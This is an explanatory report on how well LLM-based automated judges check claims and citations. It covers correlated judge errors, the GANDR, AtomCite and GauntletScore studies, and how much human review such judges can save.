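Adding more automated judges helps less than one might expect, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, had 32 models judge how pairs of sentences relate, using pairs from three datasets that many people had already labelled. Measured by right and wrong answers, the 32 judges were worth only about two independent votes. By another measure, their combined answers matched the spread of human opinion about as well as those of two to four randomly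 chosen people would.

The design effect, used earlier for claims from the same answer, shows how this can happen. If the errors of every pair of judges have a correlation of 0.45, then 32 judges give only as much information as 32 ÷ (1 + 31 × 0.45), or 2.1, independent ones. An unlimited number would give only as much as 2.2. Li and colleagues similarly estimate that their panel had already reached 94 to 96% of the best match with human opinion that any number of similar judges could achieve.

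Choosing judges that made different mistakes helped more than adding judges. In panels of five or seven, replacing one or two of the strongest models with weaker ones chosen this way raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The items were sentence pairs that people often interpret differently, so judges' mistakes may be less alike when they check a plain number against a source. Even so, a team shouldn't treat agreement among several models as independent confirmation.

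### How citation checkers fared against people

GANDR, a legal research tool from Qian and colleagues, labels each claim in its answers as supported, partially supported, unsupported or miscited. Two annotators with legal training labelled 148 of these claims without seeing the tool's verdicts. They agreed on 131 of them (88.5%, kappa 0.846). The tool's labels matched theirs on only 45.8% of those 131 claims (kappa 0.275).

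GANDR was more reliable when it only had to flag claims that lacked full support. The annotators judged that 80% of the claims it flagged lacked full support, and it flagged 88% of all the claims they judged that way.

The 88% probably overstates the share of faulty claims that GANDR would catch in ordinary use. The researchers drew equal numbers of claims from each of its four labels, so flagged claims made up about three-quarters of the sample. Judging from the published percentages, the annotators faulted 77 of the 96 flagged claims and 11 of the 35 that GANDR had passed. If it passed 80% of claims in ordinary use and these proportions held, it would catch only about 39% of the faulty ones. Thirty-five claims are too few for a precise figure, but enough to show that a pass from GANDR isn't a reason to skip a check. The tool ran on a fairly small open model, and a stronger one might do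 better.

Acting on such verdicts automatically can also make answers worse. In one test, the tool rewrote any answer in which fewer than 95% of claims passed its own check. The share of answers with the right conclusion and traceable citations fell from 70.8% to 48.1%.

In *AtomCite* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the same group tested a program that compares each claim with both the text and an image of the cited page. They had six models answer questions about scanned documents and cite pages. A script labelled a citation wrong if the claim contained the right answer but the cited page wasn't on a list of pages known to support it. This produced 2,468 apparent errors.

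At least one checking program disagreed with the script on 914 of these. Two people then independently examined all 914 without seeing any labels or verdicts. In 450 cases, they found that the cited page did support the claim and the script had mislabeled it, presumably because the list of pages was incomplete. They confirmed 355 errors and disagreed about the other 109. So at least 18% of the benchmark's original labels were wrong.

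The researchers report 1,909 validated errors, including 1,554 that no program had disputed. People checked only 50 of those 1,554 and found no mistakes, but with a sample that small, up to about 7% of the 1,554 could still be wrong.

The faulty labels had made a version of the program that used only the page's text appear better than the full version. The script had counted all 2,468 citations as errors, and the text-only version flagged almost everything. With Gemini as the underlying model and the corrected labels, the text-only version caught 99.7% of errors but wrongly flagged 43.8% of supported claims. The full version caught 97.7% and wrongly flagged 5.5%. All the errors it missed were cases of partial support.

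The audit also shows that a good automated judge can direct people to the labels most likely to be wrong. People found errors in about 443 of the 608 labels that AtomCite disputed, but in about seven of the 306 that only the weaker programs disputed. How a team uses a model also matters. In a separate test with planted errors, a single prompt to a Claude model passed 22.8% of unsupported claims, while AtomCite passed 5 to 6%.

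Hobbs and Hinson tested their software, GauntletScore, on LLM-AggreFact, a public collection of 29,320 human-labeled claims from 11 datasets. On average across the datasets, it caught 77% of unsupported claims and passed 81.9% of supported ones. The average of the two rates, called balanced accuracy, is 79.5%. That is level with the best published result, which suggests that the remaining errors are hard for current checkers or that some of the human labels are wrong.

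GauntletScore first checks each claim with two inexpensive models, and adds a third unless both rate the claim as supported with high confidence. The two models alone settled 20% of claims, and 98.7% of those verdicts were right. A team might reasonably skip human review of such claims if an error would do little harm, but it would still have to deal with the other 80%. The software did worst at catching errors in summaries of full-length news articles, where it found only 33 of 57 unsupported claims. Hobbs and Hinson's study comparing its verdicts with those of human evaluators is still under way.

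### Whether judges can replace most human review

The case for replacing most human review with automated judges is strongest when the aim is to find errors and the source is available. AtomCite caught nearly all of the errors, and a judge can check every claim in a batch, which few teams could afford to have people do. Human judgments are also an imperfect standard, since the two annotators in the AtomCite audit agreed on only 84 to 89% of the disputed claims. Newer models will probably make better judges.

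The case against is that somebody has to find out how often the judge is wrong, and its performance on one collection of claims is a poor guide to the next. GANDR, AtomCite and GauntletScore were also all tested by their own developers. For estimating an error rate, even a good judge may save little. The table applies each judge's published results to a chatbot with the stated share of wrong claims, and gives the largest share of human checks it could save with a random sample:

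| Judge | Errors caught | Correct claims wrongly flagged | Most it could save if 7.5% of claims are wrong | Most it could save if 1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastmere's judge (invented) | 67% | 1% | 53% | 25% |
| AtomCite with Gemini | 98% | 5.5% | 54% | 14% |
| GauntletScore | 77% | 18% | 14% | 2% |

AtomCite catches far more errors than Eastmere's judge but saves hardly any more human work, because it raises more false alarms. All three judges save less work as the chatbot improves, since false alarms then outnumber real errors. A judge's rate of agreement with people doesn't show this drop. If only 1% of claims were wrong, Eastmere's judge would agree with people on 98.6% of them, up from 96.5%, but would save only half as much work. Both real tools were tested on difficult claims, so they may raise fewer false alarms in ordinary use.

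On this evidence, automated judges can replace most of the human search for errors, except where a single missed error could do serious harm. People still need to check a random sample, though it can be small. If Eastmere's reviewers checked all 600 flagged claims and a random 350 of the 9,400 that the judge passed, they would find about 509 errors and estimate the overall error rate to within 1.6 points. If they checked 950 random claims without a judge, they would estimate the rate to within 1.7 points but find only about 71 errors.
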